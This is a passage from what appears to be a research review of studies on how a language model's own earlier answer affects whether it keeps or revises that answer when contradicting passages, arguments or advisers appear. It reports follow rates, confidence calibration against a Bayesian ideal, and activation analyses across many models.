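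Jeripity Venkata also fitted a regression that predicts the odds of a model following the sentence from the logarithm of page views. For Claude, the slope was −0.391, so the odds fall by about 59% when page views increase tenfold. If Claude followed the sentence in 90% of cases at one level of page views, it would follow it in about 79% at ten times that level. The number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, which might show whether a fact is disputed or unstable, did not improve the prediction once the regression included page views. However, that count covers the whole entry, not just the fact in the question.

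One explanation is that models store frequently repeated facts more firmly, and that answering first makes them draw on this knowledge when the sentence contradicts it. But popularity is also linked to whether the first answer was right, and the regression did not control for that. In the reported-answer condition, Llama followed the sentence in 83.0% of cases when its first answer was wrong and 56.6% when it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Jeripity Venkata gives no such breakdown for the real first turn, so it is unclear whether the additional answers Claude kept were mostly right or wrong.

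Some of the sentences were also absurd. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of US senator Rand Paul, and another gave the director of the television series *Breaking Bad* as John Farrow, who died decades before it began. A model can spot such mistakes more easily when it knows the subject well. Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted nearly all the sentences when they had not answered first, so absurdity alone can't explain their gradient. But the absurdity may still have made it easier for them to keep their first answers.

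### Why "You said" has little effect on some models

GPT-5.5's follow rate was almost the same whether or not the prompt reported a first answer. A model may treat "You said" as another claim by the user. Jeripity Venkata suggests this only for closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. This is plausible because developers train chat models on transcripts with markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

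Llama and DeepSeek, whose weights are public, did react to the reported answer. Llama's follow rate fell by 15 points, and a real first turn did not lower it further. Jeripity Venkata did not test why the two groups differed. Five models are too few to show that closed weights matter, since the models differ in many other ways.

### Other differences between the prompts

Jeripity Venkata included the words "New source disagrees" only in the real-first-turn prompt. The mention of a disagreement may lead a model to check its memory before accepting the sentence, and the word "source" may make the sentence more credible. The 14-point falls for Claude and GPT-5.5 therefore combine the effect of answering first with the effect of these words. The comparison between a reported answer and a real turn has the same problem.

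The models answered the bare question with no length limit, so the stored reply may also have contained more than a name. A reply that explained its answer would have put supporting text in the prompt, and Xie and colleagues found that such text makes models more likely to keep their answers.

A single sentence also poorly represents a Wikipedia article, whose introduction surrounds the answer with dates, names and other details. Fouilhé and colleagues found that passages elaborating on a false claim persuaded all their models more often than the bare claim did, so a real article might weaken the effect of a first answer. Keeping a first answer would also do more harm with articles than with Jeripity Venkata's false sentences, because articles are usually right and, on average, half of the five models' first answers were wrong.

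This is a single-author study with several errors in its text. Its discussion gives GPT-5.5's follow rate on famous facts as 94.6%, but the table gives 71.0%, and 94.6% is the rate for obscure facts. A reference listed under Augenstein's name has the identifier of Xie and colleagues' paper. The introduction reports that Longpre and colleagues' models ignored the document 47% of the time, whereas Chen and colleagues quote 47% as the share of answers that followed it. The tables are consistent with one another, and the errors are in the discussion of results and the coverage of earlier research, but these errors are still a reason to want a replication.

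### The same advice with and without an earlier answer

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) makes a closer comparison between advice given with no earlier turn and advice given after the model's own reasoning and answer. The advice was a short note naming an answer, sometimes with a rationale. With no earlier turn, bad advice turned 28 to 40% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. When the model's own correct reasoning came first, a note giving only a wrong answer changed 1.9% of its correct answers, and a note that added a false rationale changed 20.5%.

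After answering, the model tended to keep wrong answers as well as right ones, unless it received an argument. Among a group of questions it had first got wrong, a note giving only the right answer corrected 80.2% when there was no earlier turn, but only 23.3% when the model's wrong reasoning came before the note. Adding a true rationale to the note raised the 23.3% to 71.4%.

The earlier turn contained reasoning as well as an answer, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the answer alone. Most of the protection did not depend on the model having written the text itself. On the questions that passed an audit, the effect was in the same direction but smaller.

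### Arguments against a right answer

Arguments can make models abandon many right answers, even after they have committed to them. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. Each of seven models wrote arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options. In a fresh session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, it received the message "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct", followed by one of the arguments, and answered again.

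The table gives the share of correct answers that the models abandoned. In the last column, the message also included a true statement that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session.

| Model | Argument with no author named | Argument attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
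| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Longer arguments made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments overturned 48.4% of right answers and ten-sentence arguments 50.2%, although the two smallest Qwen models gave up right answers about 10 percentage points more often when the arguments were longer. When the models challenged one another, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in how often right answers were overturned, and which model wrote the argument explained only 12.0%. When Nikeghbal and colleagues used the argument for each question that had changed the most models' answers, Qwen3.5-9B's rate rose from 45.8% to 69.4%, while GPT-5.1's rose only from 21.3% to 23.6%.

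The rate also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 20.9% in elementary mathematics, where a model can redo the calculation, and 80.8% in moral disputes. It was 62.6% in "global facts", where a model has to rely on memory, much as it does for PopQA.

Attributing the argument to the model raised the rate in all seven models, including the closed model GPT-5.1. This does not fit easily with the idea that closed models ignore what a user tells them they said earlier. But the tests differ in that "You said" gave GPT-5.5 a reason to keep its answer, while Nikeghbal and colleagues' note gave GPT-5.1 a reason to change it.

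These rates don't measure the effect of answering first, because every model answered before reading an argument. Llama-3.1-8B's 97.3% is compatible with the first answer offering a little protection or none. The models also ran with their reasoning modes switched off. The experiment counted only correct first answers, so it can't show whether good arguments correct wrong answers.

### Real documents with and without an earlier answer

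In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) compared models' replies to the same real documents with and without an earlier answer. They took 709 questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of hard questions whose answers require several web pages. Its developers had OpenAI's o3 model search the web for evidence and saved the pages it cited, so the documents are not limited to Wikipedia articles.

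Pagadala and colleagues tested four models with downloadable weights, each on the questions it had answered wrongly from memory. They gave the model up to 3,000 words of excerpts that included the right answer. In one condition, the excerpts followed the question. In others, a turn attributed to the model came before the excerpts and gave its wrong answer, either confidently ("The answer is ...") or as a best guess it was unsure of.

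| Model | Right with no first answer | Right after a confident first answer | Repeated a tentative first answer | Repeated a confident first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 73.2% | 57.2% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

Three of the models corrected nearly all their mistakes whether or not they had answered first. Nemotron, made by Nvidia, lost 102 right answers and gained 18 when its confident wrong answer came before the excerpts, so its accuracy on the 523 questions fell by 16 percentage points. It was also the weakest at finding the answer when there was no earlier turn, which may have made it easier for an earlier answer to influence it.

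Nemotron repeated its earlier answer nearly four times as often when the answer was worded confidently as when it was worded tentatively. Similarly, Nikeghbal and colleagues found that the answers models later abandoned had contained more hedging. But that hedging may reflect how well the model knew the answer, whereas Pagadala and colleagues changed the wording and kept the answer the same.

An earlier answer had more influence when the documents did not settle the question. Pagadala and colleagues also supplied documents that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Gemma declined to answer 383 of these questions when it had no earlier turn, but it repeated a confident wrong answer from its own earlier turn on 160 of the 383. In a smaller test, they gave five models excerpts selected to settle nine of the questions, and none of the models repeated an earlier tentative answer. A short,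 unsupported sentence like Jeripity Venkata's is probably stronger evidence than documents that lack the answer but weaker than excerpts that settle the question. This could explain why models as capable as Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted it more often than Gemma resisted real evidence.

Every first answer was wrong, so the comparison can't show whether answering first protects right answers from misleading documents. The questions are also obscure, so a first answer is likely to be a guess. The earlier turn used a fixed sentence instead of the model's original reply, and each condition had only one reply per question, drawn with some randomness.

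### Wikipedia passages and a visible draft

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with real Wikipedia text. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,870 questions from memory and got 47.4% right. It then answered each question again in two separate prompts, both with five Wikipedia passages, but only one included its first answer as a "candidate answer". With passages from one common search method, accuracy was 53.7% with the first answer in the prompt and 49.1% without it.

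Kashani Motlagh and colleagues don't report how many right first answers turned wrong in the prompt without the candidate, but their other results set a minimum. They trained a program to choose between the first answer and the one given without the candidate, and it chose a right answer on 57.08% of questions. The answer given without the candidate was right on only 49.12%, so on at least 7.96% of questions the first answer was right and this one was wrong.

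| Prompt | Final accuracy | Wrong to right, share of all questions | Right to wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer shown, with an instruction to keep it unless the evidence clearly supports another | 53.65% | 9.32% | 3.05% |
| First answer shown, with an instruction to choose the best-supported answer | 52.74% | 9.84% | 4.48% |
| First answer not shown | 49.12% | at least 9.70% | at least 7.96% |

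As a share of the 47.38% of questions first answered correctly, the harmful revision rates are 6.4%, 9.5% and at least 16.8%. The wording of the instruction therefore explains part of the difference, but showing the first answer may explain more. The correction rates are 17.7%, 18.7% and at least 18.4%. The last figure is a minimum, so it's unclear how many corrections the visible answer prevented.

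Another model, OLMo 3 7B, did slightly worse when it saw its first answer, getting 40.6% right instead of 41.6%. Only 29.2% of its first answers were right, so it had fewer right answers to keep and more mistakes to correct.

The instructions still differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering first. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues told the model to treat the evidence as authoritative only when the prompt had no candidate answer. The candidate also appeared in the user's message, and nothing showed that the model had written it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) has a similar prompt, which combines an answer with text from Wikipedia pages and tells the model to leave the correct parts of the answer unchanged. That instruction encourages the model to keep the answer, whoever wrote it.

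Comparing results across studies doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models Wikipedia-based evidence about PopQA questions in separate calls. On average, the models corrected 81.0% of their wrong answers and kept only 13.4% of their right ones when the passage contradicted them. Ma and colleagues found correction rates of 40 to 65% in their two-stage test with Wikipedia lead paragraphs. This gap may not be an effect of answering first, because Zhao and colleagues also used different models, averaged over ten languages and made sure that each supporting passage named the right answer, which a lead paragraph may leave out.

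### A test that would isolate the effect

A clean test would use two transcripts for each question, both ending in the same user message containing the Wikipedia introduction and the question. One would begin with the question and the model's original reply. The other would begin with an unrelated question and reply of similar length, so that both had the same number of turns. Both would use the same instructions and sampling settings, and neither would mention a disagreement. A second pair could include "New source disagrees" in both transcripts to measure the effect of that phrase.

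Each article would need a true version and a version with a believable false answer, and the questions would need to include some the model first answers correctly and some it gets wrong. For each kind of conflict, the effect of answering first is how often the model follows the article when it hasn't answered first, minus how often it follows the article when it has.

Whether the effect is useful depends on how often the model is right at the start. Using the accuracy formula given earlier, where A is the share of right first answers, answering first raises final accuracy when

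A × (fall in harmful revision rate) > (1 − A) × (fall in correction rate)

A 5-point fall in the harmful revision rate offsets a fall of up to 20 points in the correction rate if 80% of first answers are right, but only about 2 points if 30% are right.

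## Why does a model's own earlier answer hold it back?

A model becomes more confident in an answer when it can see that it gave that answer earlier, even without new information. Psychologists call the similar effect in people *choice-supportive bias*, the tendency to judge an option more favourably because they chose it. The experiment that measured the effect most directly in language models also found that they overreact when another source disagrees. Together, these tendencies can lead the same model to hold on to its answer in one conversation and change it easily in the next. It is less clear whether the effect depends on the answer being the model's own.

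An earlier paper, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, tested 19 models on memory and evaluation tasks adapted from human studies. It found that models may describe or rate their initial choices too favourably. It did not focus on how readily models give up an answer when someone disagrees.

### The same answer, visible or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model with downloadable weights, which got about three quarters of these questions right. They measured its confidence using the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy more closely. This measurement added nothing to the transcript, whereas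 a person who had stated a confidence level would remember it.

A second prompt repeated the question and showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It then described another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers made up this adviser and its answer, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The model then chose again. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of display, advice and stated accuracy.

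The table shows how often the model's final choice differed from its first. It also shows how far the model's final confidence in its first choice was above or below the ideal, which the next part explains.

| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible | Confidence against ideal, hidden | Confidence against ideal, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
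| Supporting | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| **All** | **32.5%** | **13.1%** | | |

The 12% is calculated from the overall rate, since the three kinds of advice were equally common. It measures chance variation, because the model had no new information and could not see its first answer. When the model could see that answer, this variation disappeared, and it changed its answer only when the adviser disagreed.

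The effect appears in confidence even where no answers changed. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gemma received no advice, this increase was unjustified, because it had chosen the answer using the same weights it was now using to judge it.

### Overreacting to disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer, a calculation that uses Bayes' rule to combine the model's initial confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, the ideal new confidence is

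p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

An ideal observer keeps its answer whenever its own confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. For example, if the observer is 75% confident in one of two possible answers and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other, the observer's confidence falls to 56%, and it keeps its answer.

With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer's when the adviser disagreed, but only 1.095 times as much when the adviser agreed. When Gemma could see its answer, the ratio for disagreement was still 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

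When its first answer was hidden, Gemma often changed its answer even if the adviser who disagreed was only 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. It switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. That threshold rose to 0.92 for advisers with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for those with 70%, whereas the ideal observer would have switched only below 0.60 and 0.70, respectively.

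Rough arithmetic with the average figures shows how the two effects combine. If a model starts with a confidence of 0.75, seeing its own answer without any advice raises that to 0.96. If an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the ideal confidence is 0.56. A model that can't see its answer drops to about 0.27 confidence and switches, while one that can see it ends at about 0.59 and keeps it. If the adviser's accuracy is 80%, the ideal confidence falls only to 0.43, but the confidence of the model that sees its answer falls to about 0.32. The boost from seeing its answer makes the model look stubborn when advice is absent or weak, but its overreaction to disagreement lowers its confidence too far when the advice is slightly stronger.

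This also explains why Gemma's confidence was close to the ideal when it could see its answer and the adviser disagreed. Two large errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Hiding the answer removes only one of these errors, so it may not improve the model's judgement.

The other models showed the same two tendencies in different proportions. The last two columns compare each model's change in confidence with the ideal change when the answer was hidden.

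| Model | Changed under opposing advice, hidden | Changed under opposing advice, visible | Confidence gain from seeing the answer | Reaction to opposing advice | Reaction to supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 | 2.58 × ideal | 1.10 × ideal |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 | 3.40 × ideal | 1.26 × ideal |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 | 2.44 × ideal | 1.08 × ideal |
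| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – | – |

Confidence figures for o1-preview are missing because OpenAI did not make the model's probabilities available. Without advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when that answer was hidden and 0.7% of the time when it was shown. When the adviser disagreed, showing the answer reduced changes by only 4 percentage points. Seeing its earlier answer therefore mostly reduced GPT-4o's random changes. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not respond to the advice at all. These figures come from the July 2025 preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026.

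The adviser model gave only a letter and a numerical accuracy, whereas a Wikipedia passage gives content without a stated accuracy. Without that number, there is no ideal answer to compare with, so the 2.58 can't be applied to passages. The formula also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, although the prompt said that both had learned from exactly the same dataset.

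### Is the model just copying?

The simplest explanation, that a model repeats its visible answer without reconsidering the question, does not fit the results of a test by Kumaran and colleagues. They gave a model a very easy task, choosing which of two two-digit numbers was even, and in one condition replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, the model changed the substituted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its own correct answer in 8.8%, so it must have reconsidered the question.

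This rules out blind copying, but the model may still have some tendency to repeat the displayed answer. It kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, even though it could do the task perfectly. Copying may also matter more for obscure factual questions, where the model can't easily work out that the displayed answer is wrong.

A second control tested whether the bias arises simply because text in the prompt has more influence than knowledge in the weights. The researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model no longer had to rely on memory. It changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible. The bias was about as large as before, so having the facts in the prompt is not enough to remove it, although finding one city in a list of 400 is harder than reading the opening of a Wikipedia article.

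### Does it have to be the model's own answer?

In a third control, the second prompt said that the original answer came from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models stick to an answer because it is their own. But the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have given Gemma a reason to discount that answer.

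In a later experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, *Position Matters More Than Channel* found that the model's worked solution protected it from a misleading note about equally well whether the solution appeared in the model's own turn or as another participant's. When the note that followed named a wrong option, the solution reduced the harm by 22.3 percentage points in the model's own turn and by 22.2 as another participant's. When the note gave a false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. These results don't rule out an extra five points of protection from presenting the solution as the model's own.

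These results may not conflict, because Kumaran and colleagues showed the model only an answer's letter, while the later study also showed reasoning. Reasoning gives the model grounds for an answer no matter who wrote it. When the later study kept the model's own answer but removed its reasoning, protection against a false argument fell by 8.8 points. The closest match to Kumaran's control would be another participant's answer without reasoning, but the results for that condition were inconclusive because about a fifth of the replies were cut off at the length limit.

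Studies of confidence suggest that a model may hold to an earlier answer partly because the answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. They tested six models with downloadable weights on multiple-choice questions and measured confidence in three ways. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points higher.

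Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted each of the four options in turn as the answer, so most of the answers were wrong and many were ones the model would not have chosen. Placing an answer in the model's turn was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 198 to 315% when they appeared as its own answers and 135 to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The gap varied widely, and was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B when it gave its confidence as a percentage. The question in that version also used "your answer" for the model's turn and "the answer" for the user's, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

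This may help explain why replaying X in GPT-5.5's own turn changed how often it followed a false sentence, while telling it "You said X" hardly did. A model seems to place less of the extra confidence in an answer that appears in the user's message.

### Passages the model wrote itself

A similar preference might affect how models treat passages. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models of the time both a retrieved passage and one generated by a language model. The models tended to favour the generated passage, even when it was wrong. This was partly because it resembled the question more closely, while the retrieved passage was often an incomplete extract. The preference is therefore not clear evidence that a model recognises its own writing.

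Changing only the stated author of a text avoids this problem. All seven models that Nikeghbal and colleagues tested gave up right answers more often when the prompt attributed the opposing argument to them. Being credited with a text can therefore lead a model to abandon its first answer as well as to keep it. This suggests that a model may give a Wikipedia passage less weight if its earlier turn contains a written explanation as well as an answer.

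### When several others disagree

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) hid models' answers in a test of group pressure. A model first completed a factual statement, such as one about the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. Three scripted participants then gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. The test used only statements that the model had first completed correctly. In the hidden condition, "(answer submitted)" replaced the model's first answer, and in the absent condition the model had not answered before.

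| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Gave in, no earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Three of the models gave in to the group less often when they could see their own earlier answer, though the size of the effect varied widely. Llama gave in more often, possibly because seeing its answer made the disagreement with the group more obvious. The format may also have contributed, since Llama received the participants' statements in a user message while the other models read them in a plain transcript.

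The result for Qwen3.5-4B also suggests that a placeholder can itself make a model give in more often. The model gave in 27 points more often when a placeholder replaced its answer than when it had not answered at all, though the wording of the request also differed and may explain part of the gap. Kumaran's "xx" placeholder could have had a similar effect, which would make the difference between hidden and visible answers larger than the effect of answering first.

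Ni and Zou treat these comparisons as exploratory, and the pressure came from other participants, not documents. Even so, the differences among the models are a reason not to generalise from Gemma 3 12B.

Removing a model's earlier text can also cause new mistakes. *AhaPro* (2026) tested this with rebuses, puzzles in which pictures stand for words or parts of words. It removed two newer models' earlier reasoning but kept the picture, the task and a note about evidence that conflicted with their answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus then kept a wrong answer 31.7 percentage points less often, and Qwen 3.8 Max 38.6 points less often. But the share of answers they corrected rose only slightly, so most of the additional wrong answers they gave up did not become right ones. Both models also made more mistakes on puzzles they had been getting right.

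### Inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the effect in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted either "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" The model then answered a different question about the same topic. The two versions of the conversation differed only in the inserted token, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer.

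Armstrong subtracted the activations after "No" from those after "Yes" to get a direction, a pattern of activation that the model can have more or less of. Armstrong then averaged the directions from many questions to get one shared direction for each model. When the amount of this pattern was held constant across a range of layers, at most 17% of the first answer's effect remained in any of 22 models. With a random direction, at least 75% remained in the 19 models that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

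A model's first answer often pushed its second the opposite way, so it would be wrong to call this a stubbornness direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in only 19% of question pairs. Some of these reversals are sensible, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less likely to call it mainly a hobby. But in a version of Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs where a first "Yes" made a second more likely rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. Removing the direction also changed many answers to single questions in a few models, so it carries some of a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

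Armstrong's result therefore shows that a model records its earlier answer in a simple form and that this record influences later answers. It does not show how the record affects the model's answer when the same question is asked again with a passage that contradicts the earlier one. The first answers were also inserted rather than produced by the model.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, came closer to measuring how ready a model is to stand by its answer. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. It later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know." In four models that answered without extended reasoning, the confidence rating generally predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When the models rated their confidence in words, a right answer had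 a higher rating than a wrong one in only 53 to 65% of random pairs, where chance would give 50%. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were higher for the right answer in 62 to 80% of pairs.

In two Gemma models, activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would later give or withhold it, even though the model had not yet been told it would have to decide. In Gemma 4, adding a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer. A model's claim to be sure is therefore partly a sign that it will keep its answer, but only weak evidence that it should. However, the decision involved no opposing source, so a model's readiness to give an answer may differ from its readiness to defend it.

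Ni and Zou also examined models that gave in, using a technique that estimates which words an intermediate layer is making the model likely to output. In the Sagrada Familia example, they looked for "Spain", a link the model needs to reach its answer but which no one mentions. Models that gave in often still showed traces of this link. The traces appeared in all four models when the first answer was hidden, so the models could work out the link again from the question. A visible first answer may therefore affect which of two available answers the model states, rather than remind it of a fact it would otherwise lose.

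### Repetition, evidence or learned consistency

Simple repetition probably contributes, but it can't explain why the wording of an answer matters. The table shows how often the models tested by Pagadala and colleagues repeated a wrong answer from their earlier turn when it was tentative and when it was confident. It counts only replies that committed to an answer.

| What the model then received | Tentative first answer | Confident first answer |
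|---|---|---|
| No documents | 84.2% | 95.2% |
| Text on the topic without the answer | 58.6% | 81.8% |
| Text with part of the evidence | 29.5% | 53.2% |

The models seem to have given more weight to confident answers than to tentative ones, and less to either kind as the documents became more informative. This suggests that they weren't merely repeating a name they had seen, because then tentative and confident answers should have had about the same effect.

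This fits the idea that a model treats its first answer as evidence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model uses a visible answer as a proxy for the reasons it chose that answer. That is reasonable when the earlier turn contains a calculation the model won't repeat. When the turn contains only a name recalled from the weights, becoming more confident because of it counts the same evidence twice. By this reasoning, another model's answer should count for at least as much as the model's own, since the other model may make different mistakes, but it had no effect in Kumaran and colleagues' control.

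A preference for consistency learned from dialogue could explain that asymmetry. People usually stand by what they have just said, so a model trained to predict text would learn to continue a speaker's turns in the same way. This would also explain why the model assigns more confidence to an answer in its own turn than to one in the user's.

Armstrong's comparisons are only a limited test of the idea that instruction tuning taught models to be consistent. If it did, a first "Yes" should favour a second "Yes" more often after tuning. Instead, the share of pairs in which this happened fell from 93% to 48% in Mistral-7B, from 74% to 52% in Qwen3-4B and from 63% to 44% in Qwen2.5-7B. But consistency between different questions sometimes requires different answers, and ordinary training text also contains many conversations. A more direct test would show a model the same first answer and contradicting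 passage before and after instruction tuning, placing the answer once in the model's own turn and once in someone else's.

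## When Wikipedia is right and the model is wrong, does the model correct itself?

Models usually correct a wrong answer when a passage plainly states the right one. In the two-stage test that comes closest to showing a model a Wikipedia article, four small models corrected about three in five of their mistakes on PopQA. Some of their failures probably came from notes that lacked the answer. Overall accuracy may still not rise, because models also drop right answers after reading unhelpful passages. A model that already answers most questions correctly therefore needs much better passages to benefit.

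### Correction rates with a reference note

Ma and colleagues ran the two-stage test described earlier on four models with downloadable weights and 3 to 8 billion parameters. The reference note for PopQA was the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia page. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the note came from one or more Wikipedia pages. For EX-FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true or false, it was an annotator's explanation of the verdict.

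| Model | PopQA: right at first | PopQA: mistakes corrected | TruthfulQA: right at first | TruthfulQA: mistakes corrected | EX-FEVER: right at first | EX-FEVER: mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 67.6% | 44.4% | 15.6% | 62.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.2% | 62.1% | 39.7% | 17.1% | 59.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.8% | 61.6% | 39.5% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 86.4% |
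| Qwen3-8B | 24.7% | 59.2% | 40.3% | 7.3% | 66.0% | 81.2% |

The correction rate here depends far more on the questions and notes than on the choice of model. The models' rates differ by less than 10 points within each dataset, while the same model's rate differs by up to 74 points between datasets.

EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so a model that changes a wrong answer always gets it right. The notes also make the verdict easy to see. For example, one claim is that an American company based in Austin, Texas, makes the Tesla Model S, and the note names Tesla, Inc. as the maker and describes the company in almost the same words as the claim. Three of the four models gave up more than 90% of their right answers on this dataset when a user merely suggested the wrong one, so their corrections may be due as much to receiving a second message as to its contents. Qwen3-8B gave up only 36%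 of its right answers that way, so its 81% correction rate is better evidence that it used the note.

TruthfulQA questions had four options, so a model that replaced every wrong answer with a random pick from the other three would correct a third of them. All four models corrected less than a third. If their new answers were right at least as often as random picks, Qwen3-8B kept at least 78% of its wrong answers, and the other three models kept about half or more.

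### Does the note contain the answer?

A model can fail to correct itself because it keeps its answer despite the note or because the note doesn't supply a better one. Ma and colleagues don't report how many of their notes contain the correct answer. For TruthfulQA, a language model searched Wikipedia and wrote each note in 35 to 90 words, with a quotation to support every statement. The model's instructions allowed notes that only explained why a misleading answer was unsupported.

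Some of these notes require reasoning. One question asks for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile, and the answer is Nauru. According to the note, Nauru is the third-smallest country, at 8.1 square miles, and Monaco, at 0.80, is the second smallest after Vatican City. The model has to work out that Monaco and Vatican City are both smaller than one square mile. If it first answered "Monaco", it will also find that name in the note.

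The PopQA notes are often more direct. For example, the paragraph on Magdeburg describes the city as the capital of Saxony-Anhalt, which answers the question. But PopQA also includes questions about facts that an opening paragraph may leave out, such as the name of a person's father.

Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*. They searched Wikipedia introductions for facts by matching linked names to Wikidata entries. For 65% of PopQA questions, they found no introduction that contained the fact. If the answer really were missing that often, Ma's models would have needed many lucky guesses to reach correction rates of 59 to 68%. The search probably missed many facts, since it relied on links and articles don't link every name or occupation they mention.

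Results from two papers suggest that the models could have done better if their passages had contained the answer. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested small models on PopQA facts they didn't know, using a collection that stored the facts as clean single sentences. The search found the right sentence for 98% of the questions, and the models answered 97 to 99% correctly. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a small model that looks up facts as it writes, and examines 45 of its wrong answers to PopQA questions. In 32 cases the retrieved text lacked the answer, and in 12 the model had not looked up the right fact. The model had the answer and failed to give it in only one case.

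Neither test showed a model its own earlier answer, so these figures are closer to an upper limit for a two-stage test. If Ma's models corrected 90 to 97% of their mistakes when the note contained the answer, and none when it didn't, then the notes contained the answer for roughly 61 to 75% of the questions the models first got wrong. That is plausible but only a guess. Searching each note for the accepted answers would give the real figure.

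A small model can answer wrongly even when the passage contains the answer. Maekawa and colleagues gave Flan-T5-small, which has only 60 million weights, passages that supported the right answer, and it answered 78.1% of the questions correctly. One passage described Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Samuel Annesley and Mary White and the mother of John and Charles Wesley. When asked for Charles Wesley's mother, the model answered "Mary White", the name closer to his in the sentence.

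### Real documents that always contain the answer

Kortukov and colleagues avoided the problem of missing answers by using six datasets whose documents contain the answers. In their separate-call test, the models rarely kept a wrong answer. Llama2-7B kept one in 1.6% of cases on average and Mixtral-8x7B in 2.2%, with a range of 0.1 to 6.2% across the datasets. Both models corrected about 77% of their mistakes and replaced about 21% with another wrong answer.

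The instructions encouraged the models to use the documents. Kortukov and colleagues tried 30 wordings and kept the most accurate one for each of the six datasets. For four datasets, that wording told the model to extract the answer directly from the text.

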